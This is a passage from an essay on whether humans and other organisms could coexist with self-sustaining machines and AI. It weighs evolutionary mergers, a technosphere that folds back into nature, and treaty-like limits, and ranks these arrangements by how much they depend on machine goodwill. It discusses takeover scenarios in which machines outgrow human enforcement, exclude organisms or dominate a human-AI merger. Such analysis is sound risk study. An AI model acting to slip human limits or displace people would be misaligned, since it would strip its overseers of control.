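Hochberg says such a transition would not necessarily be threatening, since many earlier ones involved a loss of autonomy but led to stable and complex forms of life. Rainey's later paper is more troubling. Like Blackmore, Rainey suggests that humans could end up like mitochondria, and adds that having created AI would not protect them. The paper also describes cancers that have escaped the body they began in and now spread between animals, including one that has killed most wild Tasmanian devils. A new lineage that arises inside an old one can therefore become either its partner or its parasite.

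Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, is more optimistic. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, and thinks human intelligence took off when people began living and cooperating in societies. He regards AI as the next major transition. In his talk *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he compared the new role he expects for human thought with the roles ancient microbes found inside complex cells. In Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, a conversation with him, the theorist Benjamin Bratton remarks that such transitions keep what came before: "All of what came before us is still inside us."

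Evolutionary transitions look less harmful to the partners involved than they were, because the partners they discarded left few traces. Those that survived also changed a great deal, as mitochondria did. Nobody has proposed merging AI with oaks or herring, which would benefit from a merger only if the new individual needed them.

### Technology that folds back into nature

The philosopher Lukáš Likavčan extends the idea of merger to whole planets. *The Grass of the Universe* starts from a 2009 proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that we see no civilisations spreading through the galaxy because exponential growth is unsustainable. Any civilisation that lasts must therefore stop growing. Likavčan infers that its technology would take in resources and release waste in step with the planet's natural cycles, until it became indistinguishable from them. The technosphere would be a temporary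 layer produced by the biosphere to sense and regulate itself.

Likavčan calls this a speculative corollary that still needs theoretical and empirical support. It is hard to test because, from Earth, a technosphere that looks just like nature would be indistinguishable from a planet with no technology. Likavčan acknowledges that Milan Ćirković thinks enclosing a star would be a better route to sustainability than giving up growth.

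A more basic difficulty is that a technosphere could be sustainable without containing any living cells. Lovelock's photovoltaic forests could run on sunlight and recycle their own metals for millions of years. Under Likavčan's argument, machines have a reason to stop growing and clean up their waste, but coexistence would also require a reason for them to keep organisms alive.

### Limits that people would have to enforce

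People could avoid relying on any of these reasons by limiting what machines can do. The strictest limit would be never to build machinery that can sustain itself, which defenders of substrate-needs convergence recommend. A weaker limit would reserve at least one essential step, such as chipmaking, for humans. Other limits could cap industry's use of land and energy, or require a licence for every self-reproducing factory.

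A ban on self-sustaining machinery would have to last for as long as anyone could build it. A rule with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 50% chance of lasting 69 years. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.01%. Some failures could be reversed, though. An illegal factory that needed 1.7 megawatts, like NASA's lunar seed, would have to double more than 23 times to use as much power as the world does today. Inspectors would have about two decades to find it if it doubled every year, or about two years if it doubled every month.

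People would lose the power to enforce limits on land as growing industry in space made Earth less valuable by comparison. Earth's declining relative value might seem to shorten the time the limits must hold, but people would be far too weak to enforce them by the time that value became negligible.

Competition would strain these limits most in the early years. A delay of eight doublings is trivial for an owner with no rivals, but a company or state that accepted it alone could face a competitor with 300 times as much power. Yudkowsky makes the same point about AI developers, arguing that if OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen others would carry on. He therefore wants an international treaty to stop superintelligence development everywhere. Governments have shown that they can leave a continent alone by banning mining in Antarctica since 1998, though mining there would hardly be profitable. Industries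 that serve people, which Critch wants to strengthen, would at least have a commercial interest in defending the limits.

The table ranks the arrangements from least to most dependent on machine goodwill.

| Arrangement | Need for machine goodwill | What it could protect | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that people enforce | None while people hold power | Whatever the limits cover | A rival breaks them |
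| Shared need and exchange | None until substitutes are cheaper | Useful species and skilled people | Machines find substitutes |
| Merger of humans and AI | Some, once AI controls the combination | Humans, perhaps in a minor role | Selection favours the machine part |
| Laws that machines share | A good deal | Landowners and their reserves | Machines exclude organisms |
| Earth left to organisms | Nearly total | The whole biosphere | Machines want its land, light or matter |
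| Zoo or scientific reserve | Total | Samples | Machines lose interest |

The order would change if people kept control of the machines in space, since they could then protect Earth themselves. Otherwise, the arrangements that need the least goodwill are the ones that better machines would undermine. Those arrangements could still give people time to work out how to build machines that value living things. Yudkowsky denies that any current technique can produce such machines. If he is right, the extra time would help only if the limits held until somebody found a technique that could.
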